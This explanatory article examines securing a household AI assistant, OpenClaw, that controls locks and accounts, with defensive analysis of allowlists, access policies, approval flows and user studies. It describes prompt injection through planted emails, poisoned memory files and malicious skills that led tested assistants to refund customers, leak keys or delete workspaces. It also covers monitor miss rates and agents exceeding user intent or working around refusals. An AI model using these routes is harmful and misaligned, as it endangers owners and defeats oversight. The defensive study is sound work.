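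Each node keeps its own policy in a file, and the gateway has a list that controls which kinds of command it will send to nodes. A request has to satisfy both. The gateway's list matches only exact command names, so an entry for "system.run" stops the gateway from running programs on nodes, but an entry containing the text of a dangerous command has no effect. OpenClaw's configuration checker warns owners about such entries because they look as if they work.

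A separate policy on the node helps if the owner loosens the gateway's settings and forgets that a work laptop is paired to it. It helps less against an intruder who has the gateway's credentials, because OpenClaw lets an authorised operator edit a node's approvals file remotely.

#### Why the wording of a command is weak evidence

Many different commands can have the same effect. An owner who wants to protect her photographs might prohibit "rm", the usual delete command on Macs and Linux machines. The assistant could still lose the photographs by moving them to a temporary folder, copying an empty folder over them or running a three-line program that deletes them.

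The effect of a command can also change, because "python3 tidy.py" runs whatever the file tidy.py contains at the time. OpenClaw lets an owner permit Python to run only that file, which is better than permitting Python in general. But this restriction has no effect if another entry on the list permits Python in general. For approved commands, OpenClaw also tries to record the exact file, and it refuses to run the command if the file changes after approval or if it cannot identify a single file. The developers describe this protection as best-effort, since a program can load other files while it runs.

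An allowlist is better than a list of prohibited commands because the owner doesn't have to think of every way to delete a photograph. It still depends on interpreting a command exactly as the computer will, and several of the advisories that GitLab lists concern failures to do so. Three of these failures could occur even if the allowlist's rules were sensible. In one, the software checked a command before the computer's command interpreter had expanded its abbreviations, so a program meant to process only supplied text could read local files. In another, a node could check one version of a command and run a different one. The third arose because Windows interprets some punctuation in ways that the checker did not handle.

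An assistant can sometimes use a permitted command to do something its policy prohibits. For example, a household policy might prohibit the "unlock" command but let the assistant start any routine stored on the hub. If the owner has a "Welcome home" routine that turns on the hall light and unlocks the front door, the assistant can unlock the door by starting that routine. To prevent this, the owner has to check what each permitted routine does or put the restriction on the lock itself.

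### A policy for the plumber

Phil Windley's *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026) offers a way to write rules for the request in the first section, to let the plumber in at three and lock up when he left. Windley uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that Amazon developed. He treats the assistant as the party making the request, the hub's command as the action, and the lock or lamp as the resource. Facts such as the time or whether anyone is home go into a fourth field, called the context.

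Before a tool call runs, the software sends these fields to Cedar, which permits or refuses the call. Windley's example rules forbid the assistant from unlocking doors, permit it to control lights and heating, and refuse anything the owner has not permitted. One rule lets the assistant heat a bedroom only in the evening and only when the owner is home.

His unconditional rule against unlocking would keep the plumber outside. In Cedar a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule, so adding permission for Tuesday afternoon would not help. The exception has to go into the rule against unlocking. A policy for the household might look like this, on the assumption that the owner's teenage son can also message the assistant:

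| Who made the request | Action | Device | Time window | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Unlock | Front door | Tuesday, 14:50–15:30 | Ask the owner, then allow once |
| Owner | Unlock | Front door | Any other time | Refuse |
| Owner | Unlock | Side door, garage, rental flat | Any time | Refuse |
| Son | Unlock | Any door | Any time | Refuse |
| Owner or son | Lock | Front door | Any time | Allow |
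| Owner or son | Switch or dim | Hall and kitchen lights | Any time | Allow |
| Anyone | Disarm or reconfigure | Alarm and hub | Any time | Refuse |
| Anyone | Anything else | Any device | Any time | Refuse |

The core of the first three rows would look roughly like this in Cedar, with time measured in minutes after midnight:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"openclaw",
  action == Action::"lock.unlock",
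  resource
)
unless {
  resource == Entity::"lock.front_door" &&
  context.date == "2026-10-13" &&
  context.minute >= 890 &&
  context.minute <= 930 &&
  context.requester == "owner" &&
  context.confirmed
};
```

A separate rule then has to permit unlocking, because Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. Cedar also doesn't handle the confirmation step or the single-use limit, so other software has to ask the owner, record her answer and cancel it after the door has opened.

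The policy treats unlocking and lighting differently because a mistaken unlocking can do much more harm. A hall light left on for an afternoon wastes a little electricity. A door open for two minutes may give a thief enough time to get in, and relocking it doesn't recover what was stolen. The unlocking window covers only 40 minutes of the week, so the policy refuses a planted email instruction to unlock the door at any other time, even if the model fails to detect the attack. A planted instruction to unlock the front door at ten past three would reach the confirmation step. Nothing in the policy distinguishes the plumber from someone else who arrives at the same time.

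These rules work only if the software takes the time from a clock and the requester's identity from the gateway's sender check. If the model fills in those fields, an attacker who misleads the model can also falsify the information the policy relies on. A scheduled job must also carry the identity of the person who created it, because there is no message sender to check when the job runs.

A permission rule must also use the hub's own name for an action. Windley's sample rule for the garage forbids "garage.open_door", but Home Assistant opens garage doors with "cover.open_cover", which appears in his own list of the hub's operations, so the prohibition would match nothing. The policy would still block the command if no other rule permitted it, which is a good reason to refuse by default rather than try to list every dangerous action. An owner can find such an error by requesting each prohibited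 action once and checking that the refusal comes from the policy.

The assistant must also have no other way to reach the hub. If it has the command tool and can read the hub's access token, it can send requests directly to the hub without Cedar checking them. To prevent this, the owner could give the token only to a small program that applies the policy, or restrict the assistant's account on the hub.

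Windley had demonstrated Cedar checking OpenClaw's tool calls, but in February 2026 he had not yet connected the two to Home Assistant and called the household design conceptual. His article is good evidence that an owner can express these rules in a form that software can enforce, but it doesn't show how many legitimate requests they would block or whether a household would still have them switched on after a month. He suggests the rules might weaken over time because owners add one permission at a time, first lights, then heating, then the garage, until the assistant has nearly full control of the house.

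### Accounts, credentials and stored secrets

An owner can also restrict the assistant by giving it accounts with fewer permissions. Yue wanted suggestions about which messages to archive or delete, so a read-only credential would have been enough. The mail service would then have rejected the delete commands whatever happened during compaction. This is a stronger protection than checking commands on her computer, because it applies however the assistant reaches the mail.

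OpenClaw recommends giving the assistant its own phone number, its own browser profile and, on a shared machine, its own operating system user account. Browsers usually stay signed in to many services, so an assistant using the owner's everyday profile can act as the owner on all of them, including her bank if she hasn't signed out. OpenClaw also advises turning off password managers in the assistant's profile. For company assistants, it advises against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts, and the same separation makes sense at home.

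The credential for the gateway is much harder to narrow. *OpenClaw Threat*, a critical article on the security blog flyingpenguin, says that a single token gives access to every channel and never expires unless the owner changes it. OpenClaw's July documentation supports the main part of this criticism, describing a shared token or password for the gateway's web interface as "all-or-nothing" access. Asking for fewer permissions with it has no effect, though other sign-in methods can carry narrower ones. The article also criticizes the unlimited local password guesses that made ClawJacked possible. The July documentation still mentions a general exemption from guess limits for local connections, but guesses from a web page in the browser are now limited.

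Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, and replacing a credential should make the old one useless. But according to Vulners' *GHSA-Q8FF-7FFM-M3R9 OpenClaw's Webhooks SecretRef route secret remains valid after rotation/reload*, OpenClaw could keep accepting an old webhook secret after the owner had replaced it and reloaded the stored secrets. Webhooks are addresses where the gateway receives automatic messages from other services. OpenClaw's checklist for changing the gateway token ends with a test that the old token no longer works. The same test takes a minute and would have revealed the webhook fault.

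#### Where the secrets are

OpenClaw tells owners to assume that anything in its data folder may contain secrets. The folder holds credentials for messaging apps, keys for model providers, and chat transcripts, which may include passwords the owner pasted in. The configuration file may also contain access tokens. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, warned that outsiders could read the entire configuration file, including every credential in it, through a misconfigured web interface exposed to the internet.

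Owners can now keep many of these credentials out of the configuration file. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* says the file can hold a reference to a secret stored elsewhere, for example in a password manager such as 1Password or Bitwarden. This is optional and works only for supported credentials. In the version OpenClaw documented in May, the gateway loads the secrets into memory when it starts, and it won't start if it can't find one it needs. A reference would have kept the secret itself out of the file O'Reilly was worried about, but a malicious program with enough access to the running gateway might still obtain it.

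Moving a secret out of the configuration file doesn't necessarily encrypt it. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk and setting file permissions so that only the owner's account can read the data folder. Disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but not against a malicious skill on a running machine, because the computer decrypts files for any program that has permission to read them. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that version 2.0 also stores part of the recent transcript unencrypted in the browser profile so that its interface starts faster. That transcript may include an alarm code, even if the owner has protected the data folder.

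Owners can avoid part of this problem by never typing a secret into the chat. OpenClaw has a masked tool for entering credentials and tells owners not to include them in replies to the assistant's ordinary questions.

### Reading the security advisories

GitLab's database listed more than 60 advisories for OpenClaw by June 2026, most of them about specific functions or settings in the code. Some have little to do with household permissions, such as a flaw that let oversized files exhaust the computer's memory. Many describe one part of the software accepting an identity, file path or command that another part should have restricted. OpenClaw's documentation for its optional add-on for Twitch, a video-streaming service, described a list of permitted users as a strict requirement, but the code did not enforce it that way. Another flaw let a device with limited rights approve pending commands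 by sending a chat message, although the gateway would have refused the same approval through the normal route. A third meant the software could keep using an old sandbox after the owner had changed some of its settings, because it did not detect the change.

Because of such faults, an owner could have read the page on approvals, configured everything correctly and still had a device that could approve commands it shouldn't have. These faults are a reason to use several layers of protection, because a fault in the Telegram check does less damage if the assistant has no command tool and its account on the hub can't unlock the door.

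Like the counts of damaged files, the number of advisories can't be used to rank products, since a product that nobody examines has none. The database also lists only the faults people have found. A review of every route by which a message could reach a lock would report the sound routes as well as the broken ones, and would be more useful to an owner. Advisories are useful because they identify affected versions and give developers a specific case to test in future releases.

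### One trusted owner, and the dispute over defaults

OpenClaw's developers designed the system for one trusted owner per gateway, or a group of people who fully trust each other. They intend approvals to help prevent accidents, not to protect hostile users of the same assistant from each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or user accounts. Version 2.0 added shared sessions with different levels of access, but Help Net Security reports that the developers do not consider those levels a security boundary either.

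The developers therefore close some security reports without action. They do not count manipulating the model with a planted message as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a policy, sign-in check or sandbox. They call running commands without prompts "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. A reasonable argument for this is that the owner already has full control of her computer, so software that blocks her from using it through Telegram mostly gets in her way. An assistant that asks about every command also trains people to approve everything, or to switch on automatic approval, as many users in the file study had.

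Critics object mainly to the default settings. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* argues that OpenClaw needs complete access to the operating system and command line to be fully functional, and that its default settings are an improper configuration that could leak all of a user's data. Kaspersky sells security software and has an interest in alarming people, but the documentation confirms the broad access. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw tries to keep its users alert, but that most average users are unlikely to understand the technical problems fully. He also thought that fixing individual faults would not remove the underlying difficulty, because such an assistant's access makes it both interesting and dangerous.

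The developers' argument is strongest when the danger is another person with access to the gateway. It is weaker for prompt injection, because a trustworthy owner can still ask her assistant to read an email from someone untrustworthy. OpenClaw tells owners to assume that the model can be manipulated. With the sandbox and command prompts off, a manipulated model can run any command that the owner's account can run. The assumption of a single trusted owner also fits households poorly, because family members, guests and tenants may all have a legitimate reason to control a light, but far fewer of them should control the front door.

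Some of OpenClaw's defaults are cautious. The gateway accepts only local connections and requires a credential, new senders need approval, and the assistant's browser cannot open addresses on the home network. Version 2.0 also blocks any installation that would expose the gateway to a network without authentication. These settings mainly restrict who can reach the assistant and what its browser can open. The settings for running commands are based on the assumption that the owner wants whatever the model requests.

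Stricter defaults would make OpenClaw harder to set up and run, because a sandbox that uses Docker requires beginners to install Docker, which can also fail. According to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), the team set out to simplify installation. But easier installation also brings in people who are less likely to find and change a sandbox setting, which strengthens the case for a safe default. NanoClaw, which runs its agents in containers, shows that an assistant of this kind can be isolated by default. A sensible compromise would be for OpenClaw to keep full access available to owners who ask for it, and to start everyone else with the sandbox on, the command tool off and no permission to unlock anything.

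## Confirmation steps: experiments and interviews with people

The policy for the plumber's visit contains the entry "Ask the owner, then allow once". At five to three on Tuesday, the software will pause and message the owner, who will be in a meeting, to ask whether it should open the front door. This can go wrong in two ways. The software may do something other than what she approved, which is an engineering problem. She may also approve a request she would have refused if she had read it properly, and only research with people can show how often that happens.

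### What an approval covers

OpenClaw's approval flow for commands handles the engineering problem fairly well, once the owner has switched it on. When the assistant tries to run a command on a node, OpenClaw prepares a fixed description of the exact program and arguments, the folder it will run in, and the agent and chat session that requested it, and stores this description with the approval question. When the owner approves, the gateway uses the stored version, and it rejects the run if the command, folder, agent or session has changed since the question was sent. OpenClaw also won't run an approved script if it detects that the file has changed in the meantime.

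This is called binding. Without it, a manipulated model could request approval for a harmless command and substitute a different one while the owner is reading the request.

If no screen or chat is available to show the question, OpenClaw refuses the command by default (it "fails closed"). The owner can change this so that unanswered requests go ahead for listed programs or for all programs. Refusal is a sensible default for unlocking a door, because a plumber waiting outside can ring the owner. During a leak, though, it would keep the assistant from shutting off the water, so an owner might permit that one action in advance.

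These approvals apply only to commands that run on a computer. If the assistant has a separate tool for the door lock, that tool needs its own confirmation step, valid only for the particular lock, the action and the person who asked. The request also needs an expiry time, so that an owner who taps "approve" at midnight doesn't unlock the door for a plumber who left that afternoon.

### "Allow always" and automated reviewers

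"Allow once" covers only the command in the question. "Allow always" adds an entry to the list of permitted commands, so later commands that match it run without confirmation. A cautious owner can override this by setting OpenClaw to require confirmation for every command, regardless of earlier answers. On the messaging network Matrix, OpenClaw offers the answers as emoji reactions, with a tick for "allow once", a cross for "deny" and an infinity sign for "allow always". The reactions are convenient, but an owner who means to allow a command once could permanently allow it by tapping the wrong emoji.

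Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. They argue that "always allow" answers steadily widen what an agent can do, and that these systems have no principled way to narrow it. In the plumber's case, a user who tapped "always allow" by mistake could give the agent standing permission to unlock the front door, when it needed permission for only one visit.

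Another way to reduce the number of questions is to have a second model answer most of them. In OpenClaw's "auto" mode, listed commands run immediately and the rest go to an automated reviewer before a person has to decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar reviewer for its coding agent in more detail. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders only those.

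The complete process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic staff and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A household reviewer could similarly treat "let the plumber in" as permission to switch off the alarm.

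Wang, Li and Tian object to relying on such reviewers because an attacker who can manipulate one model may be able to manipulate the other, and because users' instructions are often ambiguous in ways that no model can resolve without asking. Hiding web pages from the reviewer partly answers the first objection. The second is consistent with the misses that Anthropic found, and better models may not solve this problem, because only the user has the missing information.

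### How often people catch a dangerous request

People who answer many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. This figure alone is little evidence of approval fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

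In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through an outside research firm, to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring, and approving the command did no harm. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six that the reviewer missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

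Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous commands appeared at random times, and people who get through 50 requests may be faster and less careful. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to justify making automated review the default for Claude Code in August. Even so, the overall refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that a moderately more careful group would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

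Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These sessions had real stakes, but users had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work.

Users describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Participants described their real work with coding agents, but from memory. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said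 that close checking defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

A household assistant will probably ask for confirmation much less often than a coding agent, which may ask dozens of times during one task. An owner who sees two requests a week won't be as fatigued by them as someone answering her sixtieth that afternoon, but she may have other reasons not to read carefully, such as being in a meeting.

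### Asking fewer questions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for household users, because its 113 participants did not work in software. Yan recruited them online in the United States and paid them $10 to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel, purchases and personal data. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. The whole simulation was scripted and involved no real accounts or money.

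One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered only the questions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The software then applied their rules.

| Who decided | Participants | Questions per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average time, including setup |
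|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every question (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the automated reviewer, but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the randomisation, but the result was similar among the people recruited before that change.

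The rules failed to protect people mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. An "ask" rule blocks an action only if the person refuses it, and participants approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action, but then set an "ask" rule for the category it belonged to. In 24 of those cases, the participant approved the action when asked. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked the two unnecessary actions without blocking any necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

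Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many owners would consider helpful, and 30 of the 34 people who answered every question approved it. Approving a public post that the user was travelling is harder to defend, since the post tells strangers that the house may be empty. Seven of the same 34 people approved it, as did 15 of the 31 whose own rules had sent them the question.

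The automated reviewer removed eight questions per person and approved none of the seven unnecessary actions by itself. Participants who had the reviewer still approved 46% of those actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered every question. This is a weak test of approval fatigue because answering 18 questions took little more than two minutes, but it does suggest that asking fewer questions won't help much if people tend to agree with whatever they're asked. The rows in the plumber's policy that refuse actions outright therefore provide most of the protection, and an owner should be reluctant to change any of them to "ask".

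### Showing the effect of an action

People may also approve dangerous requests because they can't see the danger in the text they are shown. Zhong and colleagues found this in some of their reports of damaged files, where users had approved commands whose effects they couldn't see. Sometimes even knowing the effect of the next step isn't enough to recognize the danger. Suppose the assistant asks to send "visit-notes.pdf" to the plumber. The owner knows the plumber, and the filename looks harmless, but the assistant made the file from several sources, including its notes on the household, and one page contains the alarm code.

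*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing such connections. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant made decisions about 12 simulated requests involving email, calendars, documents and purchasing, six of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

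| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

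Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people using either of those interfaces approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

So an owner should see "Unlock the front door once, before 15:30" and her original instruction to the assistant, with the option to inspect the command. For the file, she needs to see "This document contains your alarm code". Software outside the model has to produce these statements from a record of what happened, because a manipulated model could describe the file as harmless. Hossain and colleagues used such a record in their design but did not test what people do when the statement is wrong.

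The percentages are probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look closely, while an owner might see a dangerous request once a year. Even under these favourable conditions, people using the best interface approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

When Hossain and colleagues let the monitoring software block actions by itself, unauthorised effects fell from 52 of 120 attacked runs to six with one small model, and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. This part of the study involved no human judgement and depended on a nearly complete record of the agent's actions. But it suggests that software should block any action it can reliably recognise as forbidden, rather than send it to a tired person for approval.

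People's answers also depend on whether they think the task requires the data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people online and asked them to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with a tool, and five of the questions included data that was unnecessary for the task. Participants agreed to share this unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

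Participants shared too much far more often than too little, even though every question included a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. They were more careful with passport details and social security numbers. They chose to let the assistant always share smart-home data in 42% of cases, and financial data in 22%. The only smart-home tool in the published results controlled lights, so these answers are little evidence of how people would treat door locks. Since no real data was at stake, participants may also have been more willing to share than they would be at home.

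Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicts a person's permission choices with 85% accuracy. It could spare owners many questions, but even a correct prediction can repeat a bad choice. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline and should not count as a lasting preference.

### Approving a plan, and stopping for what can't be undone

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Some plan rejections must be requests for a better plan, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users notice danger, but it does show that they are willing to disagree when they have something worth reading.

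A plan for the plumber's visit might list four steps: unlock the front door at three, wait an hour, lock it, and report to the owner. The owner would see from the plan that the assistant was guessing how long the job would take. If it had asked her to approve each step separately, she wouldn't have noticed until the plumber was locked out. The software still needs to reject any unlock command that isn't in the approved plan, and the assistant may need to ask again just before a step as consequential as opening the door. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end, but this preference doesn't show that people catch more errors with more checks.

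Another proposal is to ask a person only about actions that could do lasting damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks anything a rule forbids, then permits low-risk actions automatically, and sends the rest to a person. Developers sort actions by how much harm each could do and whether anyone can reverse it. The design is sensible, but the paper reports no test of it.

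In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said that they check requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Among participants in Yan's study who answered every question, however, 12 of 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the same number that approved $12 of travel insurance. The timesheet belonged to a fictional person, so it may not have seemed worth protecting. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the word "permanently" makes people stop.

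A stronger check might require the owner to type the name of the door, so she can't approve by reflex. None of these studies tested such a check. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would suit a hall light but not a front door, because an owner in a meeting could miss the countdown.

It should also be clearer what a refusal covers. When an owner refuses a command, OpenClaw blocks it and notifies the agent, which may then look for another way to do the same thing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. An owner who refuses to unlock the front door presumably doesn't want the garage opened instead. The confirmation screen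 could offer "not this way" and "don't let anyone in" as separate answers, with the second adding a temporary rule that blocks every door.

### When one phone gives the order and the approval

None of these experiments took place in a messaging app, where the request would arrive among family messages, on a small screen, while the owner was doing something else. The owner would probably be less attentive than a paid participant, but these studies didn't measure this. Researchers could test it by sending consenting owners an occasional wrong request over several months and recording how many they approve.

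If the assistant accepts orders and approvals through the same Telegram account, anyone who controls that account can give both, however carefully the owner reads the approval questions. The teenager who gets past the sender check with his mother's unlocked phone can also tap "approve". In OpenClaw, an authorised operator can send a chat command that switches off approval questions for the current session, although any stricter settings in the approvals file on the computer still apply. An owner who wants to keep the questions on even if she loses her phone should therefore require them in that file.

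Approval in the same chat still helps against prompt injection. Text hidden in an email may cause the model to request an unlock, but the owner must still tap the button on their phone to approve it. This protection disappears if the assistant can operate a browser where the owner is signed in to Telegram or OpenClaw's control screen, because a manipulated model could then approve its own request.

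The alternatives differ mainly in what an intruder would need:

| Where the owner approves | Someone holding her unlocked phone | Someone signed in to her chat account elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Button or reply in the same chat | Can approve | Can approve |
| PIN typed into the same chat | Can approve after finding the PIN | Can approve after finding the PIN |
| Separate app on the same phone that checks her fingerprint or face | Stopped, unless the phone accepts a passcode they know | Stopped |
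| Second device kept apart from the phone | Stopped | Stopped |

Voice assistants have a similar weakness, since anyone within earshot can give an order. Both Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant can require a spoken PIN before unlocking a door. A visitor may overhear a spoken PIN, but one typed into a chat can stay in the history, where the next person to pick up the phone may find it. If the gateway passes the message on as ordinary text, the PIN also goes to the model provider and perhaps into the assistant's memory. The software should collect the PIN on a separate screen, outside the chat and inaccessible to the model. It should also accept only a few attempts, because a program making 100 guesses a second could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in under two minutes.

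OpenClaw can show command approvals on its control screen or in its Mac app, so an owner can already answer on a different device from the one that gave the order. She would also have to keep approvals out of the chat, because a second device adds no protection if the phone can still approve. The second device also has to be with her. If it is a tablet at home and she is at work, she can't approve a request to let a plumber in, and the software will correctly refuse to unlock the door. For most owners, a separate app that checks a fingerprint is probably the better compromise for unlocking doors, while a tap in the chat is enough for the lights.

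## Experiments on live assistants with real accounts

By default, OpenClaw runs commands without prompting the owner, who therefore depends on the model to decide when to stop and ask. Testing the model alone is a poor predictor of how often it will ask, because in a running assistant the model also reads memory files, skills and old messages, any of which can make a dangerous request look ordinary. Several research groups have therefore set up complete assistants, connected them to working accounts and tried to make them do harm.

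In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. A test program sent it messages over Telegram and checked the results outside the chat, for example by looking for an email in the recipient's inbox or a refund in Stripe's records. The researchers controlled all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no real money moved.

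The researchers wrote 12 harm scenarios. Half involved leaking private information, such as a passport scan or psychiatric notes, and half involved actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding all recent customers or permanently deleting emails. They tested four models on 88 cases each, 12 without tampering and 76 with it, and ran the whole set five times.

### A false entry and a later request

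Most of the attacks had two phases. First, a message got the assistant to write a false entry into a persistent file, which did no immediate harm. Then, in a new session, an ordinary-sounding request led to harm because the assistant used the false entry to interpret it. In one scenario, an entry in MEMORY.md described issuing refunds in batches as the owner's habit. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the assistant issued them without checking, whereas it asked for confirmation when the entry was absent. In another scenario, an entry in USER.md listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the assistant later uploaded access keys to it.

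The table shows how often the assistant carried out the harmful action.

| Tampering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| False facts or habits | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| False identity or trust entries | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Tampered skill | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

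Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the assistant acted without asking for confirmation or more information. This measure probably understates the danger to real owners, who approve many requests they should refuse.

Opus 4.6 wrote false entries and acted on them less often than the other models did. It still accepted 75% of the false entries meant for MEMORY.md. When the researchers put the entries there themselves, it acted on them 80% of the time, compared with 40% when the false claim appeared only in the current conversation. It was more likely to act on a note in memory than on a claim in the chat, even though the note could have started as a claim in a chat.

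Security researchers with experience of attacking OpenClaw wrote every scenario, and the false entries arrived as messages that the assistant could mistake for its owner's. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once an attacker is able to send such messages, but its percentages don't measure how likely an owner is to be attacked.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports attempts to plant false entries in the files of several assistants, with 30 cases for each file. On OpenClaw, false entries took hold in MEMORY.md in 53% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and in SOUL.md in 57% to 87%. On another system, the rate for MEMORY.md was only 10% to 20% with the same four models, though with three of them that system also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues call the weakness structural, meaning it comes from the assistant's design and not from any one model. The comparison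 supports this and suggests that design can greatly affect how often false entries take hold.

### Code that the model never reads

Wang and colleagues tampered separately with a skill's instructions, which the model reads, and its scripts, which the computer runs. Opus 4.6 followed malicious instructions in 3.3% of runs but ran malicious scripts in 100%. The 55.4% in the table is an average across both kinds of tampering, so this difference isn't visible there.

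One of the test skills looked up the owner's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Its instructions were harmless, but its script also deleted the assistant's workspace. When the user asked for the address, the model ran the script and got a correct answer while the deletion ran in the background.

A check that depends on the model's reasoning can't stop this unless the model reads the script. The request was harmless, the skill's description matched it, and the command only started a program with a harmless-looking name. GPT-5.4 sometimes opened a script and refused to run it, which lowered its rate to 77%. Reading the script helps, but an attacker can write code whose purpose is hard to recognise.

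A sandbox would limit the damage even if nobody recognised the code as malicious. Wang and colleagues also recommend code signing, which lets the software verify who published a script and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is harmless. Their figures are for cases where the owner has already installed the malicious skill, which is plausible because malicious packages have been found on ClawHub.

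### Defences written as instructions

The researchers tried three ways of making the assistant more careful, all on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates after tampering. They added facts about risk to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible, and general principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside services. They also installed a skill with a checklist for the model to go through before any consequential action, including whether the owner had clearly requested it and whether it was reversible.

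| Defence | No tampering | False facts or habits | False identity or trust entries | Tampered skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Added facts | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Written principles | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |
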